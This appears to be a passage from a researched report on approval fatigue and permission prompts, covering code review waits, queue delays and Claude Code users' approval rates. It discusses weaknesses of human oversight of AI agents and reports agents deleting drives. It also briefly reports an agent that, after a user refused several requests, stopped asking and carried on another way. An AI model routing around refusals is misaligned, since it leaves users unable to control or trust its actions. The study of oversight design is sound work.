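Some prompts get little attention even without much repetition. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied Android's permission screens in *Android Permissions* (2012). At that time, just before installation, Android listed everything an app would be able to access, and users had to accept the whole list or not install the app. In a laboratory study with 25 people, 17 per cent looked at the permissions while installing an app, and 42 per cent didn't know that permissions existed. In an online survey of 308 Android users, only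 3 per cent correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

The timing probably didn't help, because the list appeared after the user had already searched for an app, chosen it and pressed the install button. Android later began asking for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them, so a camera request appears when the user tries to take a picture. An agent's request at an approval gate has the same advantage of being tied to a particular action.

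Felt and colleagues saw some value in the permission screens, because a minority of users read and understood them. A few attentive people can protect many others by warning them in an app's reviews. Users of agents mostly lack this protection. The request to delete the shop's test database went to one developer, and nobody else would have seen it if she had approved it without reading.

### Herley's calculation

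Users may have good reason not to read a prompt. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that ignoring security advice is often sensible, because the time spent following it outweighs the harm it prevents.

His simplest example imagines an attack that hits one user in a hundred each year and costs each victim ten hours of clearing up. The average loss per user is a hundredth of ten hours, or six minutes a year. A precaution that every user must take every day is worthwhile only if it takes less than that in total:

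365 × t < f × H

Here t is the time the precaution takes per day, f is the share of users who fall victim in a year, and H is the time each victim loses. With f at 0.01 and H at ten hours, t must be below 0.99 seconds. A longer precaution takes more of users' time than the attack does, even if it prevents every attack. If it prevents only half of the attacks, the limit is about half a second.

Answering one five-second UAC prompt a day takes about half an hour a year. If a user loses ten hours to each infection, then under the expected-loss rule the daily prompt breaks even when it reduces the average user's annual chance of infection by 5 percentage points.

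Herley also compared the cost of checking for phishing with the losses it causes. He valued users' time at twice the American minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour, and assumed 180 million adults online in the United States. If each of them spent one minute a day checking web addresses, the time would be worth about $15.9 billion a year. He put the annual direct losses from phishing at about $60 million, less than 0.5% of that. On these figures, checking addresses would be worth the time only if it took each user less than a quarter of a second a day.

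Herley was most critical of SSL warnings. As far as he could tell, every certificate warning users saw in practice was a false alarm, partly because phishing sites rarely used certificates. Akhawe and Felt later found that users dismissed 70 per cent of Chrome's SSL warnings, which looks less like carelessness if Herley was right.

The calculation is open to several objections. The $60 million in phishing losses occurred while many people were already taking some care. If everyone stopped, criminals would presumably earn more and try harder, so the existing losses understate what caution prevents. The average also doesn't show that some people lose their savings, and it is reasonable to pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as people do when they buy fire insurance. Finally, 3,600 one-second interruptions may not be as bad as one lost hour, though Google's searchers reacted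 to delays much shorter than a second.

A further objection is that the user is not always the one who suffers, which matters more for agents than it did for phishing. If the developer at the shop approves a bad repair, customers pay twice, and their losses should count even if she never feels them. Herley's inequality still works if H includes everyone's losses, but then a user who skips a prompt because it isn't worth her own time may be making the wrong choice for everybody else.

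None of this justifies advice that costs hundreds of times what it could save. Herley's more lasting point is that designers treated users' time as free. But his estimates covered only seconds of attention, not the hour that a user may wait at an approval gate.

### The compliance budget

Herley evaluates each precaution separately, but people face many at once. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the effort against the benefits to themselves and the company. Most would go to some trouble for the company's sake, but only up to a point. Beautement and colleagues compare this willingness to a budget. Following each rule uses up some of it, and when it runs out, people start to look for ways around the rules.

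On this account, people don't necessarily break the most burdensome rule. Staff who must change their passwords every month may stop encrypting their files. A new prompt that takes only a few seconds to answer can still do damage if it comes after twenty others, and measuring its decision time won't reveal the problem.

Seventeen interviews can suggest such a mechanism but can't measure it, and the researchers didn't observe anyone running out of budget. DeVaan's limit of two prompts per session resembles a budget, but he measured when people became annoyed, not when they stopped complying. The idea is still useful to designers of approval gates, who should ask what else the same person has to approve that day, including requests from other products.

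### Attention as a shared resource

The makers of those other products have little reason to ask the same question. Rainer Böhme and Jens Grossklags explain why in *The Security Cost of Cheap User Interaction* (2011). They treat a user's attention as a limited resource that every program can use without charge. An unnecessary prompt wastes a little of it, which harms the user and every other program that might need the user's attention for something important. Economists call this a negative externality, a harm that someone imposes on others without compensating them. It usually leads to overuse, as when anyone may graze cattle on a common pasture.

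The maker of a program may benefit from asking too often. People blame the maker if something goes wrong without a prompt, but if the user approved the action, the maker can point to that approval. Nobody holds the maker responsible for interrupting users with thousands of prompts about harmless actions.

*Trained to Accept?* (2010), by Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, provides some evidence that habits formed on one kind of prompt can make people less careful with another. They varied the wording and layout of a consent request shown to more than 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users agreed more readily when the request looked like a software licence agreement, apparently because years of accepting licences unread had taught them to accept anything similar, even in a tool for people who care about privacy.

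UAC fits the argument well. Hundreds of thousands of programs triggered its prompts, and each developer could avoid rewriting a program by leaving users to answer the prompts. The problem arose even within one company, where the Internet Explorer and Windows teams took up the same user's attention with double prompts.

Böhme and Grossklags discuss a tax on each prompt a program shows. The tax would be awkward to collect, and a software maker might avoid it by leaving out a warning that users need. An operating system can ration requests more simply, because every program on the computer has to go through it. Microsoft did this when it reduced its own prompts in Windows 7.

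Maruccia reports in *Windows 11's next security push borrows heavily from smartphones* that Microsoft plans to have Windows ask users before an app gets access to files, the camera or the microphone, as phones do. The feature is also supposed to show people what AI agents are doing on their computers. Windows 11 26H2 already includes a setting for how long a user's consent to one of an agent's capabilities lasts. An administrator can choose anything from one hour to a year, and the default is 30 days, according to TecnoAndroid's *Windows 11 26H2*.

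If an agent uses a capability ten times a day, a 30-day consent replaces 300 requests with one, but the user approves 299 of those uses in advance, without seeing them. Whether this is wise depends on how much the uses vary, and sending messages to different recipients varies much more than reading the same calendar every morning.

### Better warnings and adherence

The history of Chrome's SSL warning suggests that better design can lead more people to heed a prompt, even one they see often. Google made the safe choice a prominent button and the way to continue much less conspicuous. In a field experiment, this raised adherence, the share of warnings after which people turned back, by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released the new design in Chrome 37, adherence in ordinary use rose from 37 to 62 per cent, although the threat was the same and the users were largely the same.

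Whether people heed a warning therefore depends heavily on its design, and a high click-through rate is partly due to that design. The result also limits what Herley's calculation can show. He assumed that following advice takes a fixed amount of effort, but the new warning got more people to turn back without asking them to study certificates.

Google's designers also wanted people to understand the new warning better, but they largely failed to achieve this. Many users turned back because the page steered them to, without understanding the risk. That hardly matters when the threat is nearly always real, but SSL warnings can be false alarms, so the redesign also turned more users away from safe sites.

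If ten of every 1,000 SSL warnings concern a real attack, a redesign that raises adherence from 37 to 62 per cent stops two or three more attacks and turns people away from about 250 more harmless sites. If an attack takes ten hours of the victim's time and a false stop takes two minutes, the redesign saves about 25 hours and loses about eight, so it is worth having. If only one warning in 1,000 concerns a real attack, it saves two and a half hours and still loses about eight.

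A design that steers people towards refusal would have the same effect at an approval gate. Cutting needless requests would help more reliably. It saves the user's time whether she would have approved or refused and, according to evidence from Microsoft and from Vance and colleagues, makes her more likely to read the rest.

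## Approvals that wait for a second person

When a company sends an agent's requests to a manager or a security team, the wait can run to hours or days.

Software companies have long used code review, in which a colleague must approve a programmer's change before it goes into the product. Most programmers call a change submitted for approval a pull request, though Meta calls it a diff. Review tools record the time of every submission, comment and approval, so companies can measure the waits and run experiments on them.

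### Hours and days in code review

Meta measures how long each diff waits for reviewers, excluding the time its author spends revising it. In early 2021 the median wait was a few hours, according to Meta (2022), but the slowest quarter of diffs waited nearly a day or longer. *Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) reports that 84.7 per cent of the Meta developers surveyed were satisfied with the time their diffs spent in review. A developer's satisfaction correlated closely with how long the slowest quarter of their own diffs took. Although this is only a correlation, it suggests that companies should look at their longest approval waits as well as the typical one.

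*Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) reports that pull requests at Microsoft took an average of about 108 hours from opening to completion, including time spent waiting for the pull request's author. The sample excluded pull requests finished within a day or open for more than two weeks. The paper also examines 200 pull requests that had been open for at least 14 days. Only 70 were waiting for a reviewer, while the other 130 were waiting for the author, who might have had comments to answer or an approved change to merge. A company that records only the start and end of each request could easily blame its approvers for delays they didn't cause.

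### Reminders and named reviewers

Maddila and colleagues built Nudge, a service that predicts how long a pull request should take and sends a reminder when it takes longer. The full version first checks whether anyone has worked on the pull request recently and whether the author or a reviewer is holding it up. A basic version skips both checks. In a trial on 147 code repositories, the service randomly assigned 12,356 overdue pull requests to the full version, the basic version or no reminder.

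Without a reminder, overdue pull requests stayed open for an average of 197 hours, not counting weekends. The basic version cut this to 113 hours and the full version to 78, a reduction of about 60 per cent. Some closed because their authors gave up on them, so the trial measured how long pull requests stayed open, not how long they took to get approval.

Developers marked 73 per cent of the full version's reminders as helpful, but rated the basic version negatively more often than positively. One author complained of getting a reminder when the reviewer was causing the delay. Maddila and colleagues acknowledge that a reminder doesn't reduce the work. The reviewer puts off other work instead. The trial didn't test whether reviews became more careless.

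Meta did check for this when it tested a similar bot on more than 30,000 engineers. The bot reminded reviewers about diffs that had had no action for 24 hours. Time in review fell by 6.8 per cent and the time to a reviewer's first action by 9.9 per cent. The time reviewers spent looking at diffs did not change significantly. The effect was much smaller than Microsoft's, at least partly because Meta averaged over all diffs, most of which needed no reminder. The share of diffs that waited more than three days fell by 12 per cent.

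Reviews were also delayed when authors asked a whole team for a review, because each member could leave it to the others. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested a remedy in a randomised trial with 12,500 authors at Meta. When an author had named only a team, the software assigned the code change to one of the three most suitable reviewers, chosen at random. Time in review fell by 11.6 per cent, and the researchers found no sign that reviewers rushed. In a separate trial, recommending less busy reviewers did not shorten reviews, perhaps because authors often chose someone with more expertise instead.

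Meta's two successful trials seem to have saved time by getting reviewers to respond sooner, since reviewers apparently gave the changes as much attention as before. At the online shop, a reminder might not have got the colleague out of his meeting, but the software could have sent the request to someone else.

### A company that doubled its output

Reminders help little when reviewers have more requests than they can handle. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. They reached the target ten months later.

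| Measure | Before the rise | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
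| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore seem to have been doing nearly as much careful reviewing as they could. This didn't limit the company's output, because the company let many changes through without careful review.

Changes that still got a careful review took longer. The slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments initially took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, mainly because more of them were merged without careful review.

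When human review dropped, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly rather than rising. Many of the earlier reviews may have prevented little harm. Or the damage may take longer to appear or not lead anyone to reverse the change, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out such harm. They call the merge rate "essentially flat", but the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9 to 15 per cent. Some of those may be abandoned work, though the study doesn't link them to waiting.

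This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. Elsewhere, human review has held up better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories for AI research and development, where people continued to review about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-made pull requests was typically about eight points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between contributors.

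Meta's reviewers have also fallen behind. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that each developer produced 51 per cent more diffs than a year earlier, mostly because of AI agents. The share reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

### Why waits grow steeply near full load

A reviewer's backlog can become serious well before requests fill the working day. Suppose a security officer does nothing but review agents' requests and takes six minutes over each on average, so she can handle ten an hour. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random, the time each one needs varies randomly, and she takes them in order. The average time from request to decision is then:

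T = s / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average decision time, and ρ is her load, the share of her time that the requests take up. The average request takes five times as long as the decision itself at 80 per cent load, and twenty times as long at 95 per cent.

| Requests per hour | Load | Average response delay | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | 30 minutes |
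| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes | 2 hours |

The delay comes from requests that arrive close together. The officer can't use a quiet ten minutes in the morning to answer three requests that will arrive at once in the afternoon. At 80 per cent load she has twelve spare minutes an hour to catch up, but at 95 per cent she has three.

An extra request therefore delays other people's requests too. At eight requests an hour, users wait a combined four hours (8 × 30 minutes) for each hour's requests. At nine, they wait nine hours (9 × 60 minutes). One more request an hour adds five hours of waiting, although the officer spends only six minutes on it.

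The effect of doubling reviewers' load, as happened in the study by He and colleagues, depends heavily on the initial load. An officer who goes from four requests an hour to eight takes 30 minutes instead of 10 to return a decision. One who goes from six to twelve can't keep up, and about 16 requests are left over after an eight-hour day. The company must then add reviewers, get them to decide faster or let some requests bypass them. The company that He and colleagues studied did all three, assuming its reviewers decided faster when they approved without comment.

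Officers can decide requests sooner if they share a queue. When sixteen requests arrive an hour and two officers share one queue instead of keeping separate ones, the average time to a decision falls from 30 minutes to about 17, although each officer is as busy as before. This works only if whoever is free takes the next request, which Meta's teams often failed to do until the software assigned a specific person.

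Waits would be shorter than in the model if requests arrived evenly or all needed the same time, and longer if the approver had other duties, like the colleague at the shop. Rigby and colleagues cite a study of WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, in which reviews took longer when reviewers had longer queues. But the more active reviewers also responded faster, so some people probably answer slowly for reasons other than their workload.

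### Approval by an outside board

Some companies require approval from a senior manager or a change advisory board, an outside committee that reviews planned changes to important systems. *State of DevOps 2019*, a report by Google's research programme DORA, draws on a survey of almost 1,000 people who work in or with technology. Respondents whose organisations required such approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

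These are survey correlations, and part of the first follows almost by definition, because DORA's performance groups depend partly on how long a change takes to reach users, which includes any wait for the board. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because organisations often add approvals after something has gone wrong. A board that prevented many failures could look useless, since the organisations that adopted one had more failures to begin with. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, so they may not be typical.

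DORA's explanation of how outside approval could increase risk is still plausible. If a board meets once a week, a team may save up twenty changes and release them together. When something breaks, the team has twenty possible causes to check instead of one. DORA found some support for this in the survey, where more approvals were associated with larger, less frequent releases and more failures. A user who expects to wait a day for approval of each agent action has the same reason to combine many actions into one request, which is harder to review properly.

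DORA recommends that someone on the author's team, rather than the author, approve each change, with support from automated tests. This can also satisfy rules that the author and the approver must be different people. The guide *Streamlining change approval* (DORA) also advises companies to identify high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny and measure how long changes wait for approval. Explaining the process clearly may help too. Respondents who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group, though well-run organisations are probably better at explaining things in general.

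### Prior authorization and abandoned treatment

Studies of code review rarely show what people lose by waiting. Prior authorization in American health care offers some weak evidence. A doctor asks a health insurer to approve certain treatments in advance, and the patient waits for the decision. Without approval, the insurer may refuse to pay.

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,000 physicians in December 2025 and published the results in May 2026. *Prior auth continues to crush physicians* (Becker's, 2026) reports that 93 per cent said prior authorization delays care at least sometimes, and 82 per cent said it leads patients to abandon treatment at least sometimes. According to Medical Economics (2026), 26 per cent said it had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients, such as a hospitalisation, permanent impairment or death.

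These reports come from physicians, who have reason to dislike the system. They complete an average of 40 requests a week, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth*. The AMA campaigns against prior authorization in its current form. The insurers' trade groups say insurers have cut prior authorizations by 11 per cent under a pledge to reform.

The 82 per cent is a share of physicians, not patients. It can't be used as an abandonment rate, because a physician who sees one patient in 500 give up and another who sees one in five could both answer "sometimes". The AMA's *How insurance companies' red tape can delay patient care* describes an earlier survey with a similar result, nearly 80 per cent. In that survey, 64 per cent of physicians had waited at least one business day on average for a decision in the previous week, and 30 per cent had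 waited at least three.

Patients may give up on treatment because of a refusal or the paperwork, as well as the wait. In the latest survey, 32 per cent of physicians said insurers often or always denied their requests. Some abandoned treatments may also have been unnecessary, and the insurer would count those as successes. To separate these effects, researchers could follow individual requests through insurance claims and medical records, and compare patients who waited for approval with similar patients who didn't need approval.

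### Agents that need a second person's approval

The queue calculation carries over to agents most directly, because it applies whether a person or a program sends the requests. Agents may make the problem worse, since they can work overnight and one user can run several at once. If ten requests that each take six minutes to review are waiting when the security officer arrives at 9:00, she won't start on the last one until 9:54, even if nothing else comes in.

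Naming one approver and sending reminders only for overdue requests would probably help too, although the size of the effect may differ. Programmers who review each other's code have a reason to answer promptly because they will soon need a review themselves. A security team that approves other people's requests but never sends them any has less reason to hurry.

Code review times are a poorer guide to agent approvals. A pull request can contain hundreds of lines, whereas an agent may only need permission to send one email. Deciding on the email would take much less time, but the wait for a response might not be much shorter. A programmer waiting for review has also usually finished the change and can start another, while an agent may have to stop with most of its task still to do.

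None of these studies measured how often users abandon tasks when an agent has to wait for approval, and neither the AMA's percentages nor the company's unmerged pull requests are a substitute for that rate. A company could start by counting the requests that users withdraw and the approved requests they never return to, although this would leave out tasks that users never start.

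## How Claude Code users respond to permission prompts

Users who answer an agent's requests at their own screen don't have to wait for a colleague, but they may have to answer far more often. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published counts of how its users respond to these requests. The counts cover real work by a very large number of people, but Anthropic has been moving those people from permission prompts to an alternative of its own.

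### What Claude Code asks about

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code could originally read and search files without asking under its default settings, but it needed approval to run a shell command or change a file. A shell command is a typed instruction that can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk.

The prompt shows a command, such as one that runs a project's tests, and a short description of it. The user can approve it once, approve it and not be asked again, or refuse. A standing approval for a shell command remains in effect for that project, while one for file changes ends with the session. Some prompts also include an option to switch to what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which an automated reviewer makes later decisions.

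Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users usually get dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day. A user who reads a hundred requests for ten seconds each spends about 17 minutes a day just deciding, compared with less than two minutes if they approve each one in a second.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Before then, users had to change a setting or choose a standing approval to get fewer prompts, so the earlier figures give some idea of how many wanted fewer.

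### What a 97 per cent approval rate can establish

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent. Anthropic inferred from this that many users approve prompts by reflex, although it conceded that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The concession weakens the argument because, as with the Windows prompts, careful users also approve nearly everything if nearly everything is harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of the proportions. It examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Somebody presumably wanted most of those emails sent. But the sample includes actions for which Claude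 Code doesn't ask permission, such as reading files, so the irreversible share among actual prompts could be higher.

Users who approve 97 per cent of requests reject 30 in every 1,000. If eight of those 1,000 requests are harmful, the 30 rejected could include anywhere from none to all of the eight, so the approval rate doesn't show what share of harmful requests users catch. At least 22 of the 30 rejected requests would be harmless.

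Users may have rejected many of those because the agent was going about the task the wrong way. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, which 65 per cent chose, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34 per cent chose a risky or destructive command.

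The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is also hard to interpret. The rejection rate fell by more than half in about five months, and users may well have become less attentive. But newer models may also have proposed fewer unwanted commands. Some users had also moved to auto mode by August, so the group still answering prompts was not quite the same.

Users treated plans very differently from commands. Claude Code can outline a plan for a task and ask for approval before it starts, and users rejected 39 per cent of these plans, so they clearly don't approve everything automatically. Anthropic concludes that users examine plans more closely than commands. This is plausible, but plans also contain more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, but she seldom has a similar reason to reject a request to run the tests.

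### A dangerous command among routine prompts

To measure a catch rate, an experimenter has to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

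With so many testers, chance is unlikely to have moved the overall figure by more than two or three percentage points. It is much less certain that the figure applies to developers at work, because the testers had no codebase of their own to lose. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 82 per cent said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31 per cent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A tester who approved a destructive command may have assumed, correctly, that it could do no harm.

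The catch rate could therefore be higher among developers working on a live product. But it could also be lower, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and had seen at most one session's worth of prompts in the study. A developer who has approved thousands of harmless requests over several months has had much longer to get into the habit of approving them without reading them.

Anthropic also had a product to defend, since it published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. It reported that its automated reviewer had blocked far more of the same commands. The announcement doesn't list the commands or say how often testers refused harmless ones. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether the 143 who refused were reading closely or just refused many requests.

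The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, since the testers had equally little at stake throughout. It also fits the falling attention to repeated security warnings that Vance, Anderson and colleagues measured over a working week. But some of the decline may be due to a change in which testers were being measured. People who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than people who read each one, so the later group may have contained more careless testers.

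A review is worth less when the reviewer misses most harmful commands. In the earlier example, a $5 review looked worthwhile against an expected loss of $20, but a reviewer who stops 13.6 per cent of harmful commands prevents an average loss of only $2.72. The review is worth $5 only if the reviewer catches at least a quarter of them. A user who approves without reading spends less than $5 worth of time, but the prompt then does little except interrupt them.

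### What developers say about their own attention

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default (some chose more than one answer). Elsewhere in the survey, 70 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions, so the result depends a good deal on how the question was worded. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers consider an underestimate.

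Many respondents also said that they pay more attention to riskier requests. About 77 per cent said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. This would be a sensible way to reduce the time spent on harmless requests, provided that users can recognise the dangerous ones. However, 86 per cent of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous request.

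The interviews suggest why users stop paying attention. One practitioner found it exhausting to read and approve each request. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. A third, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said they read nothing and tested the result afterwards.

One interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. It may have found a legitimate alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A user in that position has to check what the agent did, after already spending time on the decisions.

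Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure and shouldn't count as a stable preference. This matters for products that predict a user's decisions from past ones. If a user approved a command forty times without reading it, a product that starts approving it automatically is relying on very weak evidence of what the user wants.

People may also ask for more prompts than they can use well. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants who could set rules in advance mostly told the agent to ask them each time. Yet participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task.

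Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share for any single type was lower, ranging from 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools.

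Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of other developers. The gap could easily be due to chance, although the survey was too small to rule out a larger difference. Reviewing the finished code also doesn't replace checking the actions, because a command that deletes files or sends data elsewhere may leave no trace in the code.

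Developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without checking them. This may be because seeing the exact changes gives people something concrete to check, but the survey can't establish that, since people who inspect changes may be more careful in general.

Of the developers who were aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who follow such incidents are also more candid about their own habits. Developers of safety-critical systems, which could injure someone if they failed, also reported more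 approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven types.

Both surveys used self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts, social media or, in Wu and colleagues' case, a paid survey site. Wu and colleagues discarded almost two-thirds of their 583 submissions, mostly because respondents answered implausibly fast. The percentages therefore don't describe developers in general, but they do suggest that Anthropic's concern about inattention isn't only a sales argument.

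Supervision can also be tiring without taking much time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83 per cent of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. These included understanding unfamiliar code and tracking changes across several files, so approval prompts can account for only part of the strain.

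### Standing approvals and sessions without checks

Many Claude Code users had stopped answering some or all of the prompts before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic gives these figures for June 2026:

| What users had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Written a rule that allows shell commands without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Used the mode with no permission checks, or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command | 62% of users |
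| Begun a session with permission checks off | 25% of interactive sessions |

Some of these choices, such as letting the agent run tests without asking, save the user prompts and usually add little risk. The 62 per cent includes people who made such a choice once as well as people who regularly work without any checks. It also includes people who have since gone back to answering prompts.

The rules that users wrote themselves were often much broader. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent allowed every shell command and another 43 per cent allowed a program that can itself run almost any command. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all command-line users or only of those who had written a rule. If they cover all users, nearly everyone with a rule had in effect stopped requiring approval for commands; if they cover only users with a rule, about half had. The share was growing by roughly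 five percentage points every five weeks.

The 25 per cent is a share of sessions, not of people, and some of those sessions probably ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. Three of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention to prompts because they were using a sandbox. A user who confines the agent to a copy of a project and turns off the prompts may be safer than one who approves a hundred requests on the original without reading them.

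The counts also don't show why people made these changes. Anthropic reports that Gusto, one of its customers, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. This supports the explanation that friction causes workarounds, but it is an anecdote about a satisfied customer. Other users may have decided, after months of harmless requests, that the prompts were not worth answering.

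### Experience and interruptions

Users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

Anthropic attributes this to a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that everyone started with prompts by default. Some users may have wanted fewer all along and taken a while to change the setting. The most experienced users were also an unusual group. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had completed 750 sessions by the time of the report must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much have more to gain from turning off the prompts, and anyone who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it by then.

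Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, concludes that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

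Turning off the prompts would increase interruptions somewhat even if supervision stayed the same, because users could no longer stop the agent by refusing a prompt and would have to interrupt it instead. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

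Interrupting works best when a mistake unfolds slowly. If an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, a user who is watching can stop it partway through, but deleting a database may take less than a second, which is too little time to intervene. Watching also takes up some of the time that automatic approval was supposed to save.

People also don't seem to make up for greater autonomy with other precautions. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review when the agent asked, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Some of these developers may have had good reason to trust their agents.

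### Reports of lost and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most of the reports came from issue trackers, where users post software faults, and about a third concerned Claude Code. In some of the worst cases, agents erased whole drives or home folders.

The researchers classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. Of the incidents and attacks for which they could tell whether recovery was possible, 40 per cent caused at least some permanent loss.

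How users reviewed the agent's actions was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information to decide, with a few involving both. Zhong and colleagues suggest that people accept the risk of automatic approval because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, disabled its deletion protection to let it clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

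Automatic approval thus contributed to about 28 per cent of the reports. Claude Code users let the agent work without manual approval in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of sessions, depending on their experience. If other agents' users did the same, automatic approval would be no more common in the reports than in ordinary use.

The reports show that automatic approval sometimes contributes to serious losses, but not how much it raises the risk. Someone who has lost files may not mention which settings were on, and people may turn off prompts mainly where they have little to lose. The reports also can't be used to calculate a rate of damage, because nobody reports a session in which nothing went wrong.

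The 31 reports of uninformative prompts point to a problem that closer attention wouldn't solve. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains. The prompt may not show which files the command will change, in which case spending more time on it doesn't protect the user unless they also open the script.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files they affect. The user reviews the changes together at the end instead of approving each command beforehand. In benchmark tests on 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual prompts and needed fewer responses from the user. The system still asks before an agent opens a sensitive file, because restoring the file can't undo a password leak.

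## Replacing the user's approval with an automated reviewer

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built automated reviewers that handle most permission requests. The time users save when the prompts disappear is roughly the time they were losing to them, so the results offer another way to estimate friction.

### The 720 stops that Codex avoided

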